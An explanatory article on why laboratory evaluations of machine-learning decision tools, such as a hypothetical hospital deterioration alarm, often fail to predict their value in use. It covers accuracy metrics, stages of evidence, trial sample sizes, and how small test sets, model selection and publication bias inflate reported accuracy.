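# Laboratory and Field Evaluation of Machine-Learning Decision Tools: Why Controlled Studies Often Fail to Predict Value in Use

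## What separates a laboratory evaluation from a field evaluation?

A machine-learning decision tool is a program that learns patterns from past data and turns new data into a score, ranking, alert or recommendation that a person or another program acts on. Hospitals use such tools to spot patients who are getting worse, and online shops use them to choose which products to show. Developers usually begin with a laboratory evaluation, in which they run the tool on stored data, selected cases or set tasks, and its output affects no real decision. In a field evaluation, they test it where people will use it, on live data and with ordinary staffing and constraints. Most of the published evidence comes from laboratory evaluations. Buyers pay for the tool's production value, meaning the change it brings about in health, graduations, sales or working time, net of its costs, and that change happens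 only in use.

### From data to value

A hypothetical hospital alarm predicts which patients on a ward will deteriorate, defined here as dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. Every hour, the program uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure and latest blood tests from the electronic record to calculate a risk score between 0 and 100%. When a score reaches 10%, the patient's nurse gets an alert. The nurse may go to the bedside, call a doctor, or ignore the alert because they checked on the patient ten minutes earlier. A doctor who comes may start treatment sooner than usual, which may speed the patient's recovery or make no difference. By the end of the year, the hospital has perhaps saved some days of intensive care, and it has certainly paid a licence fee and used many hours of nursing time.

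Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*, calls this kind of sequence an information value chain. It runs from a person's interaction with a system to the information received, a changed decision, a changed process of care and a changed outcome. Evaluators can measure at any of these links, but Coiera warns that a good result at one may not carry over to the next. Medical imaging has had a similar scheme since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels of evidence. These run from technical quality and diagnostic accuracy, through effects on the doctor's thinking and choice of treatment, to effects on patients and on society. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 article on tests for infectious diseases, Fryback and Thornbury considered each level necessary but none sufficient alone.

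A researcher who runs the alarm on last year's records learns how well the scores match what happened to those patients, but nothing about the alarm's effects, because no nurse saw the alerts. A researcher who gives nurses written case descriptions, with and without the score, learns whether the score changes their decisions on paper. To learn what nurses do on a busy shift, researchers need real alerts on a real ward. To learn how the alarm affects patients, they also need comparable patients whose nurses had no alarm. A trial team that counts deaths but not nursing hours will still miss the hospital's gain or loss.

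Which link matters depends on why the hospital bought the tool. Coiera gives the example of remote consultations. If the only aim is to spare patients a journey, the consultations succeed if patients make fewer journeys, the cost is reasonable, and their health is no worse than before.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose the hospital runs the alarm on the stored records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom later deteriorated, and the alarm gives each patient one score.

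| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| No alarm | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases, here 40 of 120, or 33%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity is conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. The nurse has only the alert to go on, and so needs the positive predictive value.

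Both figures change when the hospital moves the threshold. The most widely reported measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. If each patient who deteriorated is paired with each patient who did not, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who deteriorated had the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here, 50 patients deteriorated and 950 did not, which makes 47,500 pairs, so with an AUROC of 0.90 the program would have ranked 42,750 of them correctly.

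AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even if no score then reached the alarm's threshold. AUROC also doesn't account for the consequences of a missed case or a false alarm. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC cutoff can establish that a model is useful.

Dividing the scores by 100 would ruin the model's calibration, which is how closely its scores match the rates at which patients deteriorate. Among patients with a score of 10%, about 10 in 100 should deteriorate. If the 1,000 scores averaged 10% but only 50 patients deteriorated, the model would have predicted 100 deteriorations, and a nurse who took the scores at face value would overestimate the danger by a factor of two.

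Calibration matters because a threshold expresses a judgement about harm. By choosing 10%, the hospital accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one, so it treats the harm of a false alarm as one-ninth of the benefit of a true one. Net benefit, a measure that Van Calster and colleagues recommend alongside AUROC and a calibration plot, puts this weight into the sum:

net benefit = 40/1,000 − (80/1,000 × 1/9) ≈ 0.031

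Alerting for every patient would score about −0.056 by the same formula, and alerting for none would score 0, so the alarm scores higher than both. The calculation still assumes that responding to a true alarm helps the patient, and the table contains no evidence on whether it does.

### The steps of evidence

Developers of medical tools ideally gather evidence in an order that runs from cheap and harmless to expensive and consequential.

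Researchers begin with internal validation, testing the model on data from the same source as its training data, such as a third of a hospital's records held out of training. This shows whether the model has learned patterns that hold for other patients of the same kind or has merely fitted the quirks of the ones it saw. Internal validation is sometimes enough to establish accuracy. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) argues that a hospital gains little from testing a model elsewhere if it will use the model only on the population that supplied a large training set. Internal validation cannot show how the model would perform on other populations.

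External validation tests a model on data from another place, period or study. Good results are evidence that the model can work outside the setting where it was developed. But Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call a single external validation a snapshot of one place, one time and one group of patients. Researchers also usually do external validation on stored records, in which every blood result has already been recorded.

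In a silent deployment, the hospital runs the tool on live data and hides the output from the staff. Medical researchers often call this a silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as prospective testing in the intended setting that does not affect patient care. It can reveal faults that tests on archived data miss. *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 framework for running models inside electronic medical records, mentions broken data links and study groups that developers assembled with hindsight. If the developers of the alarm had excluded everyone who moved to palliative care later the same day, their test would have used information that the live program cannot have at eight in the morning. Silent deployment falls between laboratory and field evaluation because the data are live but nobody acts on the output.

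It is also the last step at which accuracy is easy to measure. Once nurses respond to alerts, they may prevent the events that the tool predicted. If they save 10 of the 40 patients the tool correctly flagged, the records will list those 10 alerts as false alarms, and the positive predictive value will appear to fall from 33% to 25%.

A pilot puts real alerts in front of a small number of staff. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 article that sets out much the same order of steps, recommends that evaluators use this stage to examine usability, how often clinicians override the tool, unintended effects on the workflow, and automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. A pilot can expose a dangerous or unusable alarm, but it can seldom establish a benefit because the numbers are small and there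 is often no fair comparison. For example, if deaths fall during a three-month pilot, the reason may be the end of the flu season.

A randomized trial, which online services call an A/B test, compares outcomes with and without the tool. Researchers assign patients, staff or whole wards to the two groups by chance, so any difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is the effect of having the tool. *DEPLOYR* describes this causal effect on a clinical or operational outcome as the ultimate test of a medical model. However, a trial measures the combined effect of the alarm, threshold, training and staffing. If it finds no effect, researchers cannot tell which step failed unless they also measured the steps between the tool's output and the outcome.

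### Efficacy and effectiveness

Trials differ in how closely they resemble ordinary work, and medicine has long had terms for this difference. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, takes the terms from the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness is the extent to which it does so in usual practice. Cochrane's third term, efficiency, relates a treatment's effect to the resources it consumes. Haynes turns the three terms into the questions "Can it work?", "Does it work in practice?" and "Is it worth it?"

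In an efficacy trial of the alarm, a research nurse might have no job except answering alerts, and engineers might stand by to repair the data feed. In an effectiveness trial, the alerts would go to whoever was working the night shift and looking after eight other patients. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Tempering implementation optimism*, attribute the difference in results to efficacy trials' selected and motivated participants, close supervision and well-funded sites. They add that even effectiveness studies often bring extra training or monitoring that ends with the study. Most trials fall between the two extremes, and researchers can use the PRECIS-2 scale to place a trial on that range. It covers nine features of a trial's design, including who is eligible, how strictly staff must follow the protocol, and whether the outcome matters to patients.

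Laboratory accuracy and efficacy are easy to confuse because both are measured under favourable conditions. Efficacy is a benefit to real patients, which researchers have not yet shown if they have only a high AUROC on stored records.

### The performance drop and the value gap

A tool that did well in the laboratory can disappoint in use in two ways. One is a performance drop, where the tool is less accurate on live data than it was in the laboratory. For example, if blood results reach the live program six hours late, it may flag only 25 of the 50 patients who deteriorate instead of 40. The other is a value gap, where the tool is accurate in use but the outcome improves less than the buyer expected, or not at all.

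The counts in the table show how a value gap can arise without any error in the software. Suppose that the alarm performs on the ward exactly as it did on the stored records, with a sensitivity of 80%, and that the nurses were already worried about 25 of the 40 patients it rightly flagged. Only 15 true alarms then gave the nurses new information. Suppose that doctors changed the treatment of 10 of those 15 patients, and that earlier treatment raises the chance of a good recovery from 60% to 70%. The expected gain is one additional good recovery per 1,000 patients, while the 120 alerts, at ten minutes each, take up 20 hours of nursing time.

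Coiera uses the same kind of calculation to value information. The expected utility of a choice is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how much the patient values it, and the value of information is the difference in expected utility between choosing with it and choosing without it. That difference is zero if the information changes no decision, and the value can be negative if obtaining the information also carries a cost or a risk.

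Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, describe an extreme hypothetical case in which an intensive care alert predicts, almost perfectly, that a patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The patient looks well, the staff already check vital signs every hour, and they would not increase breathing support because of a prediction alone, so the alert gives them nothing to do. Conversely, a model of only moderate accuracy can be valuable if it safely prioritizes patients for a scarce confirmatory test, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review.

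A performance drop and a value gap need different tests and repairs. A silent deployment can reveal a performance drop, and developers can often correct it by fixing the data feed or retraining the model. Researchers can detect a value gap only by comparing outcomes with and without the tool, and retraining will not close it if staff have no time to respond or no treatment to offer.

### Accuracy for whom, and where

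Suppose the same alarm is used in a ward where 1% of patients deteriorate, instead of 5% as in its first ward. If it still flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate and raises false alarms for the same share of other patients as before, then among 1,000 patients it will flag 8 who deteriorate and about 83 who do not. Its positive predictive value falls from 33% to 9% with no change to the program.

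Van Calster and colleagues explain that patients who resemble one another are harder for a model to rank, so its AUROC tends to be lower in a uniform group than in a varied one. Hospitals also use different scanners and laboratory kits, and patients and treatments change from year to year. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such differences between the data used to develop a model and the data it processes in practice.

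Sperrin and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a model "validated" without specifying the population and setting. In their example, a hospital in Manchester wants to use a model that detects heart attacks in patients with chest pain, and needs to know how accurate it is among its own patients. A London hospital that wants the same model needs a new validation, because the claim is now about different people. If the London hospital has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, it should describe how the two places differ, which the paper calls a validation gap. Some gap in time always remains, since a hospital uses a model only after testing it. A proper claim about the invented alarm would therefore include the wards, the year and the threshold along with the 80%.

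The same rule applies to field results. The *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, a 2024 adaptation of Fryback and Thornbury's levels, adds a seventh level, "local efficacy", because even evidence of better patient outcomes may not carry over from one hospital to another. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a self-driving car's crash rate is specific to the roads, weather and traffic in which it was measured, and that applying it to other conditions requires further evidence.

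## Why are so many studies run on small or controlled samples?

A researcher with old hospital records can test a model in weeks without affecting any patients. Testing the same model in use requires a working product, a hospital willing to take part and often thousands of people. Most studies of decision tools use only stored data, and reviews from 2025 and 2026 give a fairly good estimate of how few go further.

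### How researchers design their studies

Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, reviewed 46 studies of models that predict deaths around birth or the risk of premature birth. All 46 trained and tested their models on existing records, and none had reached a pilot. These figures may slightly overstate the lack of clinical testing, because the review also describes a Finnish model as working in a live clinical data environment, and because the search did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, directly. The two researchers acknowledge that this omission may have favoured engineering papers over clinically tested models.

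Research on blood sugar sensors is hardly further along. These sensors shine light through the skin and use machine learning to estimate glucose without a finger prick. For *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches*, Ahmed and Noury (2026) scored 245 studies for quality and kept the best 37. Thirty-five of those included no real-time test on new data, and 27 had fewer than 100 participants. The participants and the validation method counted toward the score, so the 208 discarded studies were probably no better.

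Eye disease is one of the stronger fields, with real progress in testing models on outside data but much less in studying what happens after the software produces a result. Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*, found 270 studies, of which 130 had tested a model on independent outside data. In 95 of those 130, the data included patients from another clinic or region, a prospective group, or routine care. But 200 of the 270 studies reported on accuracy or model validation, while five studied implementation and four were randomized or other interventional studies. Only 26 measured efficiency or workflow, and two measured safety.

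The literature on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is larger and follows a similar pattern. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 studies of these models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 3,561 tested the models on simulated cases or exam-style questions. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were randomized trials.

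Even among AI medical devices on sale, few appear to have been tested in registered trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a registered trial. Three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The team found registrations mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so it would tend to miss trials that hospitals ran after a device went on sale. The true number is probably higher than 34, but it would have to be many times higher to change that conclusion.

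Outside medicine, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tools that monitor a machine-learning system in use and warn its operators when something goes wrong. Although these tools are meant for live operation, only nine of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool evaluated it in live production. Another 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and 45 claimed production use without reporting any evaluation. Of those 45, 42 came from outside the academic literature, mostly from vendors' websites. One vendor cites more than 4,000 teams as users and another more than 10 billion monitored outputs, but these figures measure sales and volume and don't show how many faults the tools catch or miss.

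Few studies of medical AI examine its use in real clinical settings, but the number is growing. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, used a text classifier to sort 6,188 studies of AI for clinical decisions and found 510, about 8%, on models approved for or working in real clinical settings. Of these 510 studies, one dated from 2000 and 140 from 2023.

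### Why researchers stay with stored data

A hospital can strip the names from an archive and share copies with researchers anywhere, but developers of a live alarm need identifiable data as staff record it, because each alert must be matched to the right patient and bed. Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz describe how health privacy law in the United States and data protection law in the European Union restrict sharing between institutions, and how removing identifying details can also remove clinically useful ones. In poorer countries, they find that the obstacles are instead inconsistent records, incompatible formats, and institutions that don't release their data.

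Many researchers respond by reusing public data. Alharbi and colleagues found that 45 of their 270 eye studies mentioned at least one of ten recurring datasets. Two of the glucose studies used the same public collection of 67 recordings from 23 volunteers. Privacy may be a smaller obstacle than people assume. In the review of monitoring tools, 10 sources cited privacy and data governance as a problem, while 30 cited missing skills and unclear responsibilities.

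Ethics committees also have good reason to treat live studies more strictly. They can often let researchers use de-identified records without asking each patient, but once an alarm can change what a nurse does, a committee has to consider the harm from misses and false alarms. It may also ask for patients' consent and a plan for stopping early. Caution can also narrow the sample. Of the registered cardiovascular trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined, 42% excluded pregnant women, and trials in all specialties almost always excluded children.

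Silent and prospective studies require someone to connect the model to the hospital's systems and keep it running. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, give this as the likely reason so few teams attempt them, since a test on existing data fits an ordinary research timetable. Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz estimate that a strong neonatal model would need two to three years to get from stored data to a working link with hospital records and a pilot of at least six months. A doctoral student could spend an entire degree on that one pilot, or publish several new models in the same time. Deng and colleagues also suspect that some investigators avoid live studies because they may expose problems that did not show up in the stored data.

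Outcomes can take years to arrive, and some never do. A bank learns slowly whether its borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that reported late or missing outcomes as an obstacle to monitoring. Studies that use old records avoid this wait because the outcomes are already recorded. But Deng and colleagues say that many researchers choose an outcome because a database happens to contain it. The resulting prediction may be one that nobody can act on, which leaves little reason to try it on a hospital ward.

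Academic career incentives also favor small or controlled studies. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) estimate that researchers had published about 248,000 articles developing clinical prediction models by 2024. The estimate includes conventional statistical models and is based on 222 development articles in a random sample of 10,660 papers, with a projection for the years outside 1995 to 2020. For 1995 to 2020, they estimate that about 148,000 articles developed a model and 36,000 tested one on outside data. They suggest that funders' emphasis on novelty may discourage researchers from testing existing models. In the editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues blame a "publication-driven model development culture" and ask leading journals to make external validation a condition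 of acceptance.

These are researchers' judgements about their own field, but one detail in the sample supports them. Only 37 of the 109 articles that developed a regression model printed the final model. Other teams cannot test a model that isn't available to them, and an author who expected doctors to use the model would be unlikely to omit it.

Companies collect live data from their customers every day but often gain little by publishing it. Most AI medical devices are cleared for sale in the US through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors then value a young company by its clearance, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has measured patients' outcomes. A trial would cost such a company money and risk sales it can already make. This explanation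 fits the counts, although Abulibdeh and colleagues did not try to measure how much each barrier contributes.

Published evidence on marketed devices is limited. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found no peer-reviewed publication for 419 of 691 cleared devices. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 marketed products that analyse eye images. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 50 of the 131 studies on the others were independent of the manufacturer. Some companies publish live results, and industry teams carried out six of the nine live evaluations of monitoring tools. These counts cover only the evidence a buyer can read. Other companies may run good tests without publishing the results, in which case the counts understate how much live testing goes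 on.

### The arithmetic of sample size

Even a team with live data, approval and money may not have enough patients. Suppose that 2.0% of a hospital's patients suffer some bad outcome, and that a tool would reduce this to 1.5%. That would be a large benefit, since it prevents a quarter of the bad outcomes. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each arm of a randomized trial is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

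Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.020 and 0.015. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so about one in twenty trials of a useless tool would show a statistically significant difference. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance that the trial detects the benefit if it is real, at 80%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 people per arm. A hospital with 1,000 suitable patients a month would need almost two years to recruit both arms.

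The difference between the rates is squared, so the answer is very sensitive to it.

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | about 900 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| 2.0% | 1.75% | about 46,200 |

If staff ignore half the alerts and the benefit halves as a result, the trial needs more than four times as many people. A team can make the trial smaller by choosing a more common outcome, or a surrogate that stands in for the patient's health. This may partly explain why 28 of the 34 registered device trials used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as their main outcome. Only nine of the 34 enrolled more than 500 people.

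Assigning whole wards instead of individual patients increases the required sample size further. Researchers often do this because a nurse who has learned from the alarm may watch all patients differently, including those in the comparison group. Patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so each extra patient adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per ward and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how similar outcomes are within a ward. With 100 patients per ward and an ICC of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, and the trial needs about 21,500 people per arm.

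An accuracy figure is far cheaper. If a tool classifies 90% of 300 stored records correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points either way. Three hundred happens to be the median sample among the device summaries that gave one, according to Lin and colleagues, and 252 of the 305 summaries that gave the timing of data collection relied on retrospective data alone. Sensitivity takes more work because only true cases count towards it. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five points, a researcher needs about 246 true cases, and if 5% of patients deteriorate, that means searching some 4,900 records. With a good archive this is a database query. (Small test sets can also flatter a model, which is a separate problem.)

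With 300 people in each arm of the trial, the researchers would expect six bad outcomes without the tool and four or five with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Online companies rarely face this difficulty. A shop with 100,000 visitors a day could fill two study arms of 10,800 people each in about five hours, and it would know almost at once who had bought something. A shortage of people explains much of the missing evidence in medicine, but not why busy websites don't publish their tests.

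### The case for controlled studies

A controlled study costs little and harms no one if the tool turns out to be bad. Alharbi and colleagues cite a comparison of six platforms that build image models automatically. The models had to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, in patients from an independent institution. Google's Vertex AI had an AUROC of 0.38, worse than guessing, while other platforms reached 0.93 to 0.94. If a clinic had started with a live trial of the Vertex AI model, it might have sent home people at risk of losing their sight.

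The comparison also isolated the effect of the platform. If six clinics had each tried one platform, their patients, cameras and staff would have differed too, and any of these could have caused a poor result. Other teams can exactly repeat a test on a public dataset, unlike a test on hospital patients. Researchers can also assemble a sample with 200 cases of a disease that one hospital sees twice a year.

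Trials need too many people to be a practical way of choosing among many candidate models. Testing 20 models in separate trials of the size worked out above would take 432,000 people, whereas developers can eliminate most of the candidates in a day using stored data. *AI as an intervention* recommends that developers first make the best use of the data they have, partly through off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions and their results to estimate how patients would have fared under a different decision rule. Researchers can also build a computer model of a care pathway, add the tool to it, and estimate the effects on patients and staff. This method could catch some value gaps before any patient is involved, but few teams use it. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* started with more than 3,000 records and included only 21 studies.

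Researchers can reasonably stop after a controlled study if the tool has failed it, or if they claim no more than the study can support. An engineer who tries a new optical glucose sensor on ten volunteers, to find out whether the light carries any usable signal, does not need a trial. Sometimes a trial would be far too large for the decision at stake. A clinic with 300 suitable patients a year would take 72 years to recruit for a trial that needs 21,600. If the decision is minor and easy to reverse, the clinic can reasonably check the tool's accuracy on its own patients and then monitor it instead.

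A new trial is harder to justify when software replaces an existing test. Suppose earlier trials showed that treatment saves the sight of patients whom specialists pick out from eye photographs. If software picks out the same patients at lower cost, a new trial of eyesight would mostly repeat the old ones, though the buyer still has to check the software on images from actual use. This reasoning fails if the software picks out different people, such as those with milder disease, because the earlier trials did not show that treatment helps them.

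Researchers who say their model will improve care do not have this excuse. Deng and colleagues object that many studies state this aim but end with a test on old records. People in the field often call the result a "translational lag", a phrase Deng and colleagues consider too generous because it implies that the later steps are only delayed, when in many of these projects they were never planned.

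## How does a small sample inflate reported accuracy?

Small studies often report higher accuracy than large ones, even though a model that learns from more patients should be at least as accurate. For example, many small studies report an accuracy of 80% or more in using brain scans to distinguish people with depression from healthy volunteers. In 2018, about 170 people in 49 teams competed at the same task with scans from 2,240 people, and their models reached only 60% to 65% accuracy on a large independent test set.

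*Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition and two earlier surveys with similar findings. One, by Neuhaus and Popescu, found that accuracy fell as sample size rose. The correlations were −0.34 in studies of schizophrenia, −0.32 in depression and −0.43 in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The other, a review of 200 brain-scan studies, found the same general trend.

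The trend is weaker in research on Parkinson's disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies with a median accuracy of 95.3% and found a correlation of −0.22 between sample size and accuracy. The correlation was stronger, at −0.38, in studies that used cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into parts and test on each part a model trained on the others. It disappeared in studies with one separate test set. The review favoured highly cited papers, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

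The trend could arise without any inflation of accuracy, because large studies often recruit at several hospitals, and their patients may be more varied and harder to classify. Three other processes would produce the same trend even if small and large studies had the same mix of patients: chance errors in small test sets, choosing the best of many models, and publishing only the best results.

### Noise in a small test set

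Suppose a model is right about 65% of all patients, and a researcher tests it on 50 of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 50), or about 6.7 percentage points. In 95% of such tests, the measured accuracy will fall between about 52% and 78%, so the same model can look useless or fairly good depending on which 50 patients the researcher gets. With 1,000 patients, the range shrinks to between 62% and 68%.

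The formula requires independent cases, and a dataset may have far fewer of those than it has rows. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives the example of 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people, which is a sample of only 30 for a claim about new people. If the model gets either all or none of each person's segments right, the margin of error for its accuracy is about 17 percentage points either way, but entering 600 into the formula would give less than 4. Dividing a test set among several diagnoses also leaves fewer cases for each one. *Voice disorders classification using machine learning*, a 2026 review of 80 studies, found that test sets averaged about 100 samples and that more than half of the studies used four or more classes, so a test set of average size would have about 25 or fewer samples per class in those studies.

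Flint and colleagues measured the separate effects of small test sets and small training sets. They took 1,868 scans from the competition, half of them from people with depression. A standard model trained and tested on all the scans was 61% accurate. The team then imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 samples at every size from 4 to 150 people.

When only the training set varied and every model was tested on 300 people, small training sets produced some poor models but no impressive scores. Models trained on 20 people scored between 32% and 69%. Varying only the test set did produce high scores. A single model trained on 1,254 people scored anywhere from 35% to 95% when tested on 20 people, and reached 70% in 30% of the tests. When tested on 100 people, it scored between 51% and 79%, and reached 70% in 13% of the tests.

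All these samples came from the same pool of people, so small test sets can produce very high accuracy without any difference in patient populations. Such differences may still contribute to the trend in published studies. The effect doesn't depend on brain scans, since a program that guessed without using them showed the same general pattern. Small training sets did little harm on average, but this probably applies only to weak signals like this one, because a model would need more examples where there is more to learn.

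Chance errors go in both directions, and Flint and colleagues found underestimates as readily as overestimates. Noise alone therefore doesn't raise average reported accuracy, but selectively reporting high scores does.

### Choosing the best of many models

Developers usually try several algorithms, settings and sets of variables, and report the model that scores best. Suppose a team tests ten models on the same 50 patients, and each has a true accuracy of 65%. If the chance errors were independent, the best score would average about 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or roughly 75%. With 1,000 test patients, it would average about 67%. The inflation is smaller in practice because real models tested on the same patients share many of their mistakes.

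In *EasyClassifier*, Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026) measured the inflation on ten public datasets from fields including medicine, chemistry and political science. They split each dataset in half, compared seven standard types of model on one half by cross-validation, and tested the winner on the other half. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, so that guessing between two classes gives 50%. On average, the winner's cross-validation score was 2.5 points higher than its score on the other half. When they also prepared the data in a common but faulty way, by filling gaps and rescaling columns before separating the test cases, the average gap rose to 2.9 points. It reached 9.9 points on a small dataset of 183 births. On another dataset with random labels, where no model can do better than 50%, the best of the seven scored 55.6%.

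Hassanat and Altarawneh tested nested cross-validation as a remedy. It repeats the whole selection process within each training portion and scores the selected model on cases that had no influence on the choice. This reduced the average error on the real datasets to 0.7 points. They were testing their own software, but they have published the data and code.

Testing more patients reduces the inflation but does not make the usual margin of error correct. In the example with ten independent models, the winner's score is 1.54 standard errors too high whether the team tests 50 patients or 1,000. A confidence interval that ignores the other nine models therefore excludes the true accuracy too often at any sample size. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for indexes that summarize a patient's other illnesses. The hidden inflation grows with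 the number of candidate indexes and is worse when the data contain few outcomes for each variable.

Selection can inflate a claimed benefit as well as an accuracy figure. Researchers designing a rule to match refugees to cities cannot see how a refugee would have fared in a different city, so many use a model to predict it. The rule then picks the cities with the highest predicted employment, including those where the model is too optimistic. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) created an artificial set of refugees for whom no rule could beat random assignment. The usual method still showed an employment gain of about 60%. Of 55 papers they sampled from *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of method. Training a second model on separate data to check the rule doesn't solve the problem, because both models can be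 biased. The simulation doesn't show whether real refugee matching works. One of the original refugee-matching teams has since re-estimated its gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

### Publishing the best results

Suppose that each team tests a single model with a true accuracy of 65% on 50 patients, but only results above 75% are published. About 7% of the studies would qualify, and their average would be about 78%. The published results would be consistent with each other but about 13 points too high, even though no team had made a mistake in its analysis. Almost no study with 1,000 test patients would exceed 75%. If journals accepted large studies whatever their results, those results would cluster around 65%, and accuracy would seem to fall as samples grew.

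The three processes add up. If each team tried ten models with independent errors and kept the best, about half the teams, instead of 7%, would have a result above 75%.

Researchers have reason to suspect that this filtering is common. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a 2022 critique of the field, argues that publication rewards top scores, although a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets found no statistically significant differences among the top methods. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, a 2026 article on appendicitis in children, adds that authors can emphasize the most flattering metric or data split within a single study. Neither article can count the missing results, because they were never published.

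### Estimating true accuracy from published results

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, try to recover the true accuracy from the published figures. They assume that a team with n participants obtains

accuracy = A + αn^β + w

Here A is the accuracy that models in the field would reach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so αn^β is a penalty for limited data that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The last term, w, is a random error with a standard deviation of c/√n. Its average is ζ/√n instead of zero, to allow for the optimism that comes from tuning a model on its own test data. A team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold γ, which is lower for large studies because modest results from a large sample are easier to publish. The average published accuracy is then

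A + αn^β + ζ/√n + (c/√n) × ψ

The factor ψ is how many standard deviations the average published result lies above the average of all results. It equals φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where z is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the average of all results, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of results above the threshold.

One simulation by Saidi and colleagues uses A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.50. The table adds assumed publication thresholds of 80% for studies with 50 participants and 75% for those with 1,000.

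| | 50 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| True average accuracy | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| Average with overfitting | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Average published accuracy | 85.0% | 78.8% |

The models actually improve by almost six points with more data, but overfitting hides nearly all of that improvement, and the publication threshold makes it look like a decline.

To correct the accuracies reported in a real literature, Saidi and colleagues fit A, α, β, ζ and c to the average and spread of published accuracies at each sample size. They estimate the threshold from the lowest published accuracies. In simulations where the true curve was known, the method recovered it closely, including in a test where simulated teams chose their variables improperly and reported only good results.

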